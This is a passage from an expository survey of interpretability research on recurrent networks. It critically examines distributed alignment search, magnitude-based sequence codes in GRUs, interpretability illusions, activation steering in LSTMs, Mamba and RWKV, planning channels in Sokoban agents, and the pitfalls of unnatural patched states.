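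DAS can also fail on a network that clearly has the information. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained GRUs with 48 to 1,024 units to read up to nine tokens, drawn at random from 30 symbols, and repeat them in order. While repeating, each network received its previous output as the next input. The networks with 48 and 64 units got 95% and 97% of sequences completely right, and the larger ones got essentially all of them.

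The natural hypothesis is that the state has a separate subspace for each position in the sequence. Csordás and colleagues tested it on pairs like this one, in which they swap the subspaces for positions 1 and 3:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | X | d | Y | c |
| Source | b | 4 | a | 1 |
| Expected output after the swap | b | d | a | c |

They ran each network on both sequences, swapped the subspaces between the two states after the last token, and let the network produce its output from the altered state. The search had to find both the rotation and the number of dimensions to assign to each position. A network might well use more dimensions for the early positions, since every sequence has a first token but few have a ninth.

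Csordás and colleagues also tested the hypothesis that each subspace stores two neighbouring tokens. This would suit a network that receives its own output. After producing "d" in the sequence "b d a c", it could look up the stored pair "d a" and output "a" next. This can't be the whole mechanism, because a sequence may contain "d" twice. Most tokens belong to two pairs, so changing one token means swapping two subspaces, and its neighbours must be the same in both runs.

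The results below cover both hypotheses and a third, which the next part explains. Each figure is the percentage of interventions that succeeded, averaged over five networks of each size.

| Intervention | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap one subspace per position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Swap one subspace per pair of tokens | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
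| Add token vectors scaled by position | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The largest networks seem to keep each position in its own subspace. Their perfect score for pairs adds no separate evidence, because pair swaps must work whenever single-position swaps do. The pair hypothesis is needed for the 256-unit networks, where swapping pairs instead of single positions raises the score from 18% to 97%, and partly for the 128-unit networks. In the two smallest sizes, both kinds of swap fail almost completely, even though these networks can repeat nearly every sequence.

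### A code based on magnitude

To learn how the small networks worked, Csordás and colleagues looked at the GRU's update gate, which sets how strongly each entry of the state takes in new content. In a network with 1,024 units, the gates of different entries close sharply at different positions, so each group of entries stores a particular token and then stops changing. In a network with 64 units, all the gates close gradually and together, so each token enters the same part of the state with less weight than the one before. This suggested that the network encodes a token's position by the size of its vector rather than its direction.

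A toy version with two symbols shows how this can work. Let $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0, 1)$, and let each new token enter at 0.4 times the scale of the previous one. (Csordás and colleagues use the same factor in a toy model of their own.) The sequence "a b a" then gives the state

$$1\,(1,0) + 0.4\,(0,1) + 0.16\,(1,0) = (1.16,\ 0.4).$$

The entry for $a$ is the largest, so the network outputs "a". It receives that "a" as its next input and subtracts it at full scale, leaving (0.16, 0.4). The entry for $b$ is now larger, so the network outputs "b" and subtracts it at scale 0.4. This leaves (0.16, 0), which gives the final "a". Csordás and colleagues call this an "onion representation" because the network has to peel off each layer to reach the next.

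No subspace of this state contains the second token alone. The two entries always add up to 1.56, so all the information is in their difference, which here is $1 - 0.4 + 0.16 = 0.76$. The three terms of this sum act like the digits of a single number, so swapping the difference replaces all three tokens at once, and no rotation can separate them. We can still change only the second token by adding $0.4\,(a - b) = (0.4, -0.4)$ to the state, which gives (1.56, 0), the state for "a a a".

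Csordás and colleagues applied the same idea to the real networks. They learned a vector for each symbol and a scale for each position, then changed a token by adding the scaled difference between the new symbol's vector and the old one's. The scale has an exponential part and a linear part:

$$s_j = g\,\gamma^{\,j} + \beta j + b,$$

where $j$ is the position and each entry of the state has its own $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$. This produced the intended sequence 83% of the time at 48 units and 87% at 64. When they fixed $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1, which takes away the exponential decay, it succeeded only 21% of the time.

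Unlike a DAS swap, this intervention takes the new value from learned vectors instead of a source run's state. It also works at least 91% of the time in networks with 256 units or more, although single-position or pair swaps work there too. Csordás and colleagues think the formula can approximate the large networks' gates, which also close in order, by combining entries with different rates of decay. A high score therefore doesn't identify the code by itself. In the small networks, the evidence for the magnitude code also includes the failed linear swaps and the gradually closing gates.

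Attempts to decode the sequence also support it. At 64 units, a linear probe recovered 1% of complete sequences from the state, and a small nonlinear network recovered 4%. A probe that removed one scaled token at a time recovered 97%.

### Did the search fail, or the hypothesis?

A score of 0% could also mean that DAS can't find small subspaces in small networks. As a control, Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs that received only blank tokens while repeating the sequence. A network that doesn't receive its own output as input can't peel off tokens one by one in the same way, so it has to store the sequence differently.

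At 64 units, pair swaps succeeded 95% of the time in these networks, compared with 1% in the original ones, so the search can find subspaces in a state of this size when they exist. The scaled-vector intervention succeeded 41% of the time, compared with 87% in the original networks, so it doesn't fit every GRU.

At 48 units, however, pair swaps succeeded only 18% of the time in the control networks, which also performed the task less well. This result contradicts an appendix that describes the pair swaps as successful at all sizes. The control therefore supports the search method at 64 units but is inconclusive at 48. The smallest control networks may have had no clean subspaces to find, since they would have to distinguish about 300 combinations of symbol and position in 48 dimensions.

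A failed linear swap therefore rules out the hypothesis that the state stores the variable in its own subspace, but it doesn't show that the information is absent. The small GRUs had to store the whole sequence to repeat it, yet they scored zero on the linear swap. The same caution applies to Geiger and colleagues' LSTM.

It is unclear how common magnitude codes are. They suit a task that reads items back in order, but a model can't use them to retrieve an arbitrary item. Csordás and colleagues tested only GRUs, but suspect that LSTMs, state-space models and transformers can also learn magnitude codes.

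### Counting in recurrent networks and transformers

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, applied DAS to a task with a more obvious variable. Their networks read between 1 and 20 item tokens and a trigger token, then had to output the same number of response tokens before ending the sequence. No token named a number. The researchers left sequences with 4, 9, 14 or 17 items out of training to check that the networks could generalise, and trained every network to over 99% accuracy.

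The study compared two programs. The "Up-Down" program keeps a single count that goes up with every item and down with every response, plus a phase variable that records whether the trigger has appeared. The "Up-Up" program counts items and responses separately and stops when the two totals match.

Suppose the base run has read three items and the source run has five responses left to produce. According to the Up-Down program, swapping only the count should make the base run behave as if it had read five items and had not yet received the trigger. Also swapping the phase would make it start responding immediately. Grant and colleagues counted a trial as correct only if, after the swap, the network predicted every response token and the end of the sequence.

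In the version with three kinds of item token, both GRUs and LSTMs matched the Up-Down program better than the Up-Up program. It mattered for this result that the swaps used learned subspaces rather than individual neurons. In one LSTM with 20 units, two neurons visibly followed the count, but swapping both produced the predicted behaviour in only 39.9% of trials, and the errors had no consistent pattern. Swapping a single learned dimension in the same network, using the more general kind of linear map described below, produced the predicted behaviour in 82.6% of trials. Most of the count's influence on behaviour therefore seems to have come from a combination of many neurons.

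The swaps were also less accurate for large counts and for base and source counts that were far apart. Grant and colleagues take this as a sign that the count is graded, meaning that it behaves partly like a continuous quantity. But small counts were more common in the data used to train the networks and to fit the map, so some of the effect could come from the fitting data.

The transformers solved the task differently. In two-layer transformers, Grant and colleagues replaced the complete first-layer output at the latest token with one from another sequence. The transformers continued the original sequence's count in 96.4% of trials, whereas the corresponding swap in a single-layer GRU would have changed the count. A transformer can recompute the count at each step from the earlier tokens. With only two layers it probably has to, since each attention layer can pass a running total forward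 by only one step. A swap at one token therefore tests different things in the two architectures, and a null result in the transformer doesn't show that it lacks information about number.

### A swap that works through a dormant pathway

Successful swaps can also mislead. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe how swapping a subspace can change the output as predicted even though the network doesn't normally use that subspace.

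Suppose an activation has two entries and equals (0, 0) in the base run and (2, 0) in the source run. The first entry differs between the runs, but nothing later in the network reads it. The second entry does affect the output, but it is 0 in both runs. Swapping the whole activation therefore has no effect. Now swap only the part along the diagonal direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The source activation's component along $v$ is $\sqrt{2}$ and the base activation's is 0, so the patched activation is

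$$(0,0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (1, 1).$$

The second entry has risen from 0 to 1, which changes the output, even though this entry doesn't vary between the original runs. The runs differ in another entry, which the network ignores. Makelov and colleagues call the ignored direction disconnected and the unvarying one dormant. DAS may well pick a combination of the two, because it searches for any direction that changes the output as the hypothesis predicts.

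On the task of naming the indirect object, DAS found a direction in a transformer's MLP layer that seemed to encode the positions of names, although earlier circuit analysis had found that this layer contributed very little. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction that did represent the positions, and confirmed it with further experiments on the mechanism. They argue that swaps in the residual stream are less prone to the illusion. The hidden layer of an MLP is vulnerable because its output matrix maps many dimensions to fewer, so many directions in the hidden layer have no effect on the output.

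Mamba's layers have the same property. In Mamba-2.8b, the output matrix halves the number of entries, so at least 2,560 independent directions have no effect on the layer's output. DAS on the gated output of the recurrence could easily find an illusory direction there.

Makelov and colleagues also show that swapping one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one edit of the weights. This could explain why Hase and colleagues found that such edits can insert facts in layers where tracing shows little sign of them.

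### Is it really an illusion?

Wu and colleagues disputed this interpretation in a 2024 reply, arguing that some intuitive and desirable explanations would also count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. The toy example shows why the interpretation is debatable. If we describe the same activation along its two diagonals instead of its two entries, both components differ between the runs, and these differences affect the output in opposite directions. Swapping the whole activation has no effect because the two effects cancel, but swapping either component alone reveals its contribution.

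In this description, the network has two active pathways and no dormant one. Both descriptions fit the same numbers, so those numbers can't be used to tell which is right. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this but find cancelling pathways implausible as a general explanation, because nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would have to contain a pair of them. This is a reasonable argument about how common the illusion is, but it doesn't show which description is right in a particular case. To do that, researchers would need to show that the two pathways also matter separately on ordinary inputs, for example when one varies and the other doesn't.

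Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn the comparison between swapping part of the state and swapping all of it into a general check. They prove that, for small changes to the state, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts add up to the effect of swapping the whole. Swapping one part can therefore have a larger effect than swapping the whole only if swapping the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

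In one of their examples, the state changes by (1, 0) between the runs, and the output depends equally on both entries. Swapping the whole state raises the output by 1. Swapping only the component along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) raises it by 1.21, and swapping only the perpendicular component lowers it by 0.21. The variable lies entirely along (1, 0), so the halfway direction doesn't isolate it better, despite having a larger effect. The extra effect comes from changing the state's second entry, which the input doesn't change.

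Tanyel and Ayvaz tested DAS on fourteen transformers. When they applied it just before the output, with its usual training objective, it had a larger effect than swapping the whole state on almost all tasks. In one small model that judged film reviews, the effect was three times as large. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the effect of a whole swap rather than to make the effect as large as possible. A very strong learned effect therefore comes partly from the training objective.

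This check should work especially well in a single-layer GRU, where swapping the complete state gives a precise reference for pairs that differ only in the variable of interest. Interchange intervention accuracy records only whether the output is right, so researchers would also have to compare how far the partial and complete swaps shift the probabilities. Otherwise they could miss cases where the partial swap has the larger effect.

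### How flexible should the map be?

When Grant and colleagues used the same token for items and responses, swaps using a rotation gave GRUs fairly low scores for both the Up-Down and the Up-Up program. They therefore replaced the rotation with a general invertible linear map. A rotation requires the swapped part of the state to be perpendicular to the rest, whereas a general map allows any angle between them.

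Accuracy rose above 95% for both the Up-Down program's variables and the Up-Up program's variables in the same kind of network. Grant and colleagues point out that the count in the Up-Down program is the difference between the two counts in the Up-Up program. Suppose a state stores 5 items and 2 responses, so 3 responses remain. A linear map can rewrite this as "3 remaining, 2 done". If a swap changes the first number to 8, the map converts the result back to 10 items and 2 responses, and the network produces eight more responses, as it would under the Up-Down program. The swap controls the network reliably, but its success can't show which program the network follows.

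The linear maps didn't fit everything equally well. On another program, they reached 72.2% for GRUs trained with several kinds of item and 89.4% for those trained with one shared token. Nonlinear maps can remove this limit. Sutter and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that sufficiently flexible maps can match a network to almost any algorithm.

Suppose every input leaves the network in a different state. A flexible map can then identify the input from the state and compute the hypothesised variable, even if the network never does. After the swap, the map can convert the result into a state that makes the network give the predicted answer. The researcher would then attribute the map's computation to the network. Even a linear map may do some of this. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite an observation by Sutter and colleagues that swaps through a linear map sometimes score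 higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that the map may have learned part of the task.

The small GRUs in Csordás and colleagues' experiments store sequences in a form that no linear subspace can separate, so a researcher who allows only rotations of the hidden state will miss it. But if the researcher allows any nonlinear map, a successful swap is almost meaningless.

### Keeping a nonlinear test informative

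The magnitude code suggests a compromise, which is to allow a nonlinear map but fix its form in advance on the basis of the mechanism. Csordás and colleagues chose an exponential scale because they had seen the gates close gradually. The resulting map isn't especially flexible. At 64 units, it has 30 symbol vectors and four scale parameters for each entry of the state, or $64 \times 34 = 2{,}176$ numbers. A rotation of the same state has $64 \times 63 / 2 = 2{,}016$ free parameters, so the nonlinear intervention has about as much freedom as the linear one that failed. (Parameter counts are only a rough guide, since the two maps use their parameters differently.)

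Testing on held-out pairs can also reveal whether a map has memorised its training pairs. But a map that has learned to carry out the algorithm itself will do well on new pairs of the same kind, so the held-out pairs need to differ from the training pairs in a relevant way. For the counting networks, researchers could fit the map without any states in which the count is 7 or 12, then test swaps of those values. A map that represents the count along a line should handle these swaps, while one that has learned a separate rule for each count probably would not.

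Researchers can also test the map on networks where it should fail. If it scores high on a network with random weights, or on one that can't do the task, a high score is weak evidence about the trained network. Researchers can also fit the same kind of map to rival algorithms, which is how Grant and colleagues found that their linear maps couldn't distinguish between the two counting programs. The scaled-vector intervention's accuracy dropped to 41%, as it should, on GRUs of the same size that had learned a different code.

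A harder test is possible because the formula for the scale predicts how strongly a network should store a token at any position, including positions that the researchers didn't use to fit it. They could learn the symbol vectors and the scale from the first six positions only, and then try to change the seventh, eighth and ninth tokens. If the edits still worked, the flexibility of the map would be an unlikely explanation.

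## Writing new values into a running model

Csordás and colleagues edited GRUs by building a new value from learned vectors and writing it into the state, rather than copying a value from a second run. Researchers do something similar when they steer a model by pushing its activations in a chosen direction to change its behaviour. Successful steering shows that the model can respond to that direction, but not that the direction carries the information when the model runs without intervention.

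### Adding, rescaling and overwriting

Let $v$ be a direction of length 1, so that $v \cdot h$ measures how far the state $h$ extends along it. A researcher can add to this value, multiply it by a factor $s$, or overwrite it with a fixed value $a$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v, \qquad h' = h + (s-1)(v \cdot h)\,v, \qquad h' = h + (a - v \cdot h)\,v .$$

Suppose $v \cdot h$ is 2 after a plural subject and −2 after a singular one. Adding 3 gives 5 and 1, which leaves the difference at 4. Multiplying by 3 gives 6 and −6, which triples the difference. Overwriting both values with 2 removes the difference.

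If a later layer reads the state with weights $r$, adding $\alpha v$ to the state changes the read-out by $\alpha\,(r \cdot v)$. When two ordinary inputs produce states that differ by $d$ along $v$, this direction contributes $d\,(r \cdot v)$ to the difference in the read-out. A steering experiment therefore measures $r \cdot v$ but not $d$. If $d$ is 0.01 and the researcher sets $\alpha$ to 5, the effect is 500 times as large as the direction's usual contribution.

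A probe can show that $d$ isn't zero, but even a probe combined with steering can't show that the model ordinarily uses a direction. In Makelov and colleagues' example, the diagonal direction combines an entry that nothing reads with one that never varies. A probe along it decodes the variable, and steering along it changes the output, yet it normally carries no information to the output. To show ordinary use, an experiment has to rely on values that the model produces itself, for example by removing a whole component or swapping complete states between ordinary runs.

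The size of the edit also matters. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso averaged the name vectors they wrote into layer 39 over ordinary prompts, so their edits stayed close to values the model produces. ROME's optimised weight edits are not restricted to staying close to such values.

### Early steering of recurrent language models

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, tried to correct grammatical errors made by the LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues later ablated. They trained classifiers to predict the verb's number from the LSTM's internal states. On the second layer's cell state, accuracy averaged 91% for sentences in which the LSTM gave the right verb a higher probability than the wrong one, and 65% for the rest. The gap was already present at the subject, before any misleading noun, so they intervened there.

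They paused the LSTM after the subject, applied the classifiers to the hidden and cell states of both layers, and moved each state slightly in the direction that reduced the classifier's error. For a logistic classifier that gives the plural a probability of $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, the correction comes to

$$h' = h + 0.5\,(y - p)\,w,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the right verb is plural and 0 if it is singular. With $y = 1$, a state classified as plural with probability 0.3 moves by $0.35w$, while one classified with probability 0.95 moves by only $0.025w$. The LSTM then processed the rest of the sentence as usual.

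Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on natural sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense sentences with the same structure. There were only 41 natural sentences and 369 nonsense ones, so these gains amount to 3 and 18 sentences. Several words after the correction, the classifiers still decoded the number more accurately than without it, even from gates that the researchers hadn't edited.

Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that the classifiers pick up features that the LSTM uses. The experiment suggests that the LSTM responds to these directions. But the correction used the right answer, so higher accuracy doesn't mean that the LSTM became better at working out agreement. A push towards the wrong grammatical number would have been a useful comparison, since it should cause errors on sentences that the LSTM normally gets right. A random push of the same size would have shown how much the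 direction mattered.

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) applied a steering method developed for transformers to Mamba and to RWKV, a recurrent model that uses a form of linear attention. They used questions with two answer choices about seven behaviours, such as whether a model consents to being changed. They computed the steering vector as the average residual stream at answers showing the behaviour minus the average at the opposite answers.

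Steering changed the probability of the chosen behaviour by at most 0.15 in a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model and by at most 0.2 in a transformer of similar size. It had little or no effect on sycophancy and refusal. Paulo and colleagues reported the largest effect over all layers for each multiplier, so the figures probably overstate the effect of steering at a layer chosen in advance.

Paulo and colleagues also computed the same kind of difference for the recurrent state. Adding it steered both models. Using both vectors together had a slightly larger effect than using one alone, but less than the sum of their separate effects. They suggest that changing the residual stream already changes the state, which is plausible because the layers above the edit write the altered stream into their own states.

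A single edit to the state can affect later tokens. In one demonstration, researchers computed a state vector from the contrast between "Use French" and "Write in English". They added it once to RWKV's state, just before the model responded to a request for a story about dogs, and the model wrote the story in French. This doesn't show that the added vector persisted through the whole story, because the first few French words also make more French likely.

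### Reading and changing a plan in Sokoban

Studies of agents that play Sokoban go further by testing both whether researchers can control a state and whether the network normally depends on it. In this puzzle, an agent pushes boxes around a walled grid onto target squares. It can't pull them, so one wrong push can make the level unsolvable.

The agents are convolutional LSTMs, which have a state for each square of the grid and update it using the neighbouring squares. Each has three layers with 32 channels, so each layer's cell state holds 32 numbers per square. Before every move, the network runs all three layers three times. Each run is called a tick, and the state carries over between ticks and between moves. The agents learn from rewards alone, without a built-in model of the game.

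Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes to predict which way, if any, the agent would next push a box off each square. Other probes predicted which direction the agent would next step onto the square from. The probes read only one layer's 32 numbers for that square, but they did far better than probes that read the board itself. When the researchers held the agent still for five moves, giving it 15 extra ticks, the decoded plan better matched what the agent later did.

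To change the plan, they added a probe's vector for the desired prediction to the cell state at selected squares. The test levels had a short route, which the agent normally took, and a longer one. At every move, the researchers added the vector for "never" along the short route. They also added the vector for the required direction at the start of the long route, until the agent had taken that step. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. These are the success rates in percent, on 200 levels of each type:

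| Edited layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random vectors of similar length worked surprisingly often. One likely reason is that each level offers only two routes, so almost any disruption of the short route can favour the long one. Success varied widely between sets of random vectors, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points for the agent's route. The third layer's result for boxes is the most convincing because random vectors rarely worked there. Bush and colleagues also show examples in which the decoded plan switched to the long route beyond the edited squares, which suggests that the edit changed the wider plan and not just the next move.

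### From probe vectors to individual channels

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that another network of this type has a plan representation that predicts actions about 50 steps ahead. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected all 96 channels of that network's hidden state and found that 59 of them, which they call path channels, directly represent future movements. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value at a square means the agent will push a box right from there.

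One experiment tested whether the network needs this memory by setting a channel's previous value to zero and recomputing the channel from the current observation. The channel could still respond to the board and to other channels, but it could no longer carry a plan from one step to the next. Doing this to all 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered the share by 41.3%, so the number of channels alone doesn't explain the difference.

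The researchers also edited channels according to their labels to make the agent take a different action. Over 10,000 moves, this worked 86.3% of the time for box-movement channels, compared with 82.5% for the vectors of an earlier box probe. For agent-movement channels, it worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the probe. The agent-movement channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the researchers hadn't filtered out the moves where it was.

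Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes captured a predictive representation rather than a causal one, because the probes also put weight on channels that are only correlated with the plan. The results for agent movement support this, but for boxes the two scores differ by less than four points and their margins of error overlap. Bush and colleagues' probe vectors also controlled behaviour well, so "less precisely causal" would be a fairer description.

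The highest score, 99.7%, came from editing channels that contain only the agent's next action, spread over the whole board just before the output. Editing them controls the agent very well but reveals almost nothing about how it plans. The case that path channels hold the plan the agent ordinarily uses is strong because editing them also controls the agent, and both the memory ablation and evidence about how the network builds paths support it.

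### Why the timing of a write matters

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of interpretability research, lists tracing causal effects across state updates as one of the problems that earlier transformer studies haven't addressed. The Sokoban network shows why this is difficult. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its recurrent weights extend paths forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, one square per convolution. When two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

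A simplified example shows how the timing of an edit can change its effect. Suppose the values for "down" and "right" at a square start at 0.5 and 0.4. At each tick, the larger value rises and the smaller one falls by the difference between them, within limits of 0 and 1. The values become 0.6 and 0.3, then 0.9 and 0, so "down" wins. Adding 0.2 to "right" at the start makes "right" win instead. Adding 0.2 after the second tick gives 0.9 and 0.2, and the next tick returns "right" to 0. A researcher who tried only the later edit might wrongly conclude that the network does not use this value.

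Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed that the competition depends on specific weights. In a level with two equally good routes, they zeroed the weights connecting the "down" and "right" channels, and both routes then stayed active.

In another level, they wrote two unfinished routes into the starting state. One route was 13 squares long and the other 7, but each needed two more squares to reach the target. The agent took the longer route. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one still needed two, the agent took the shorter. The network seems to favour whichever route connects first, and short routes usually do. This case study covered one level, but it shows that a single write made before the network chooses between routes can determine the agent's whole route.

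The correct channel to write to can also depend on the time. Suppose one box has to move right through a square before another moves down through it. The network keeps the later move in a long-term channel while the earlier move suppresses the short-term "down" channel. Once the first box has moved, the suppression ends and the later move enters the short-term channel. Writing "down" into the short-term channel too early should therefore have little lasting effect.

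Bush and colleagues largely avoided the timing problem by repeating their "never" edits at every move. Repetition makes control more reliable, but it can't show how long a single edit would last. The network receives a new view of the board at every move, so it can rebuild a plan that an earlier edit removed.

Overwriting can also test a particular step in the algorithm. When a path runs into a wall, the network produces negative values there, and these appear to spread back along the path and delete it. Taufeeque and colleagues made such values positive when a neighbouring part of a plan had been about to collapse. This prevented the collapse 85.1% of the time in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. The rate may be lower in short-term channels because negative values have other uses there, including in the competition between directions.

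### When a small multiplier compounds

The same network performs poorly on boards much larger than those used in training because its path values weaken with distance. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the recurrent weights by 1.2, the width of the largest zigzag levels the agent could solve increased from 15 squares to 25.

The effect of scaling the weights compounds because the network applies them repeatedly. If a path kept 80% of its strength with each square it extended, about 3.5% would remain after 15 squares. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 would raise the 80% to 96% and leave 54% after 15 squares. A multiplier of 1.4 would raise it to 112%, and the value would grow more than fivefold unless a nonlinearity limited it. This may be why stronger scaling was unreliable. The paper reports success on a 40 × 40 level with a multiplier of 1.4, but an appendix shows that the same multiplier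 made activations chaotic and left a plan stuck on a level of the same size.

The researchers introduced the multiplier because they had seen path values fade in larger levels, and the values lasted longer after the change. The improvement therefore supports their explanation, but it doesn't show that the original network ever makes a similar adjustment itself.

### Does rescaling Mamba remove a bottleneck?

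Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, also multiply activations to improve performance, but their evidence for the mechanism is much weaker. They claim that Mamba forces diverse information through a few activation subspaces, and that amplifying those subspaces relieves the bottleneck.

To find the layer, they broke the model's parameters into sparsely used parts and calculated how evenly each layer draws on them. This measure, entropy, peaked at layer 20 of the 24 layers in Mamba-130M. Removing that layer's contribution also changed the model's output far more than removing the contributions of the layers next to it. Their conference slides report bottlenecks at about 83% to 90% of the depth in five sizes of Mamba. But the slides also describe high entropy as diverse information flow and low entropy as a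 bottleneck, which contradicts using a peak to identify one.

They then chose what to amplify in three steps:

- They recorded 768 activation values, which they call subspaces, and kept the 668 that varied most across a large collection of text. They call these "delta-sensitive", after Mamba's step size.
- They set each of the 668 to zero in turn and measured next-token accuracy. Removing any one of 435 lowered accuracy by at least 2%, while removing any one of another 155 changed it by less than that.
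- They searched for multipliers between 0.1 and 100 on the same text collection, and chose 5 for the group of 435 and 2 for the group of 155.

An activation can vary across texts for many reasons, so high variance doesn't show that it is sensitive to the step size. The two selected groups also contain 590 of the 768 values between them, or 77%, which is hard to reconcile with a bottleneck made of a few subspaces.

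Mohan and colleagues report an average gain of 8.27% over six benchmarks. Their conference abstract gives this figure for five models and the full paper gives it for seven, possibly because two modified versions of Mamba were counted as separate models. Excluding the cases that showed no improvement raises the average to about 23%, but makes the method look more reliable than it is. On their slides, they describe the gains as gains in next-token accuracy, so the figures may not correspond to the benchmarks' usual scores.

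The controls compared different layers and different sets of activations on IFEval, a test of instruction following. The unmodified model scored 72.5%. Steering the selected activations in layer 20 left the score unchanged, while steering other layers lowered it to between 59% and 69%. Within layer 20, amplifying random activations gave 67%, and amplifying all activations equally gave 61.5%.

These controls suggest that the chosen intervention does less damage than the alternatives, but they show no improvement over the unmodified model. This conflicts with the paper's claim of a 17.5% gain on the same benchmark. The paper also calls that gain the largest of six but gives their average as 23.32%, and the largest gain cannot be below the average if both figures use the same measure. Another control amplified "high-variance" activations and scored only 33.5%, although the paper also used high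 variance to identify delta-sensitive activations. The comparison with other layers may favour layer 20, because all layers received the same steering strength.

Even a reliable improvement wouldn't establish the proposed mechanism. Multiplying an activation by 5 adds no information, so it can't restore what an earlier step discarded. It can only make later computations respond more strongly to what is already there. The residual stream also carries information around layer 20, so the layer can limit only its own contribution. Scores could improve simply because that contribution was too weak for certain tasks.

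Mohan and colleagues also trained a new architecture, Stable-Mamba, to test their diagnosis. It performed better on several long-context tests, but it combined seven kinds of change, including several memory timescales and some attention. They didn't test the changes separately, so the improvement can't be attributed to removing a bottleneck in layer 20.

A more direct test would use patching to check whether specific information the model needs from earlier text normally passes through the selected activations. If the bottleneck explanation is right, amplification should help most on prompts where that route is overloaded and much less where the answer is already in the residual stream. The researchers would also need to tune the multiplier separately for each control layer, so that layer 20 had no advantage from the search.

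## How unnatural states, redundancy and measurement choices affect the result

A patch can change the answer because it put the model in a state that no ordinary text produces, and an ablation can leave the answer unchanged because another part of the model did the same job. Both results can also depend on the output measure and the prompts. These problems affect every kind of intervention, but recurrent models add a complication because they compute later states from the altered one.

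### Mixing two natural states

Suppose the ordinary states of a two-neuron layer fill a disc of radius 1. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but patching the second neuron's value from (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that the only convex shape that always contains such combinations is a box with sides parallel to the neurons' axes. To fill a box, each neuron would have to vary over its whole range regardless of the others' values, which is unlikely in a trained network.

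They also measured the problem in language models for three methods: adding the difference between two average activations, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and DAS. They used the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the least movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. For all three methods, the altered activations were further from natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. They stress that this doesn't make the methods invalid.

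Swapping a recurrent model's complete state doesn't put the model in an unnatural state, because the donor run reached the same state. Swapping only part of the state is more informative, but it mixes two runs and can therefore create a state the model wouldn't normally reach.

### When the mixture is harmless and when it misleads

Some unnatural changes have no consequences. If the next computation multiplies the state $h$ by a matrix $W$, a change $v$ with $Wv = 0$ has no effect, because $W(h+v) = Wh$. A change may also be harmless if later layers use only the sign of an entry and the patch moves that entry from 3 to 1. In a Mamba layer, though, the read vector $C_t$ differs from token to token, so a change is harmless only if it does not affect what is read at any later token that matters.

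Grant and colleagues illustrate how a patch can mislead with a small network that assigns an input to class A if any of three hidden units is active. Natural class-A inputs activate the first or second unit, and no natural input activates the third. Adding the average difference between class-A and class-B states to a class-B state makes the network answer A, but only because it activates the third unit. Someone who looked only at the output would conclude that the patch had reproduced the normal mechanism.

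One check is to project the patched state onto the nearest mixture of natural class-A states. After this projection, the third unit becomes inactive and the network no longer answers A, even though the projected state lies halfway between the two natural class-A states. An average of natural states isn't necessarily natural, so a failure after projection doesn't prove that the original patch worked through an unnatural route.

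A patch can also have a side effect that appears only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the patched state produces output A when a separate context signal is below 0.75 and a third class, C, when it is above 0.75. Without the patch, the network never outputs C while the signal is below 1. An experiment that used only context signals below 0.75 would miss this side effect.

### Following a patched state over time

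After a patch, a recurrent model computes its next state from the altered state and the next token, so the patch can have a delayed effect. Suppose two entries, $a$ and $b$, are always equal in ordinary text, both 1 after "Jordan" and both 0 after "Pelé". At each token, a third entry increases by $a - b$ whenever $a$ is greater than $b$, so it stays at 0 in every ordinary run. Copying only $a$ from the Jordan run into the Pelé run gives the state (1, 0, 0). With $a$ and $b$ unchanged, the third entry becomes 1, 2, 3 and 4 over the next four tokens. If a later layer changes its answer once this entry exceeds 3, the patch has no effect on the answer for three tokens and changes it at the fourth.

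The distance to the nearest natural state grows from 1 at the patch to 4.12 four tokens later, so measuring it only at the patch would understate the problem. A single Mamba layer can't produce this growth when its inputs are unchanged, but the layers above it can, and so can LSTMs and GRUs.

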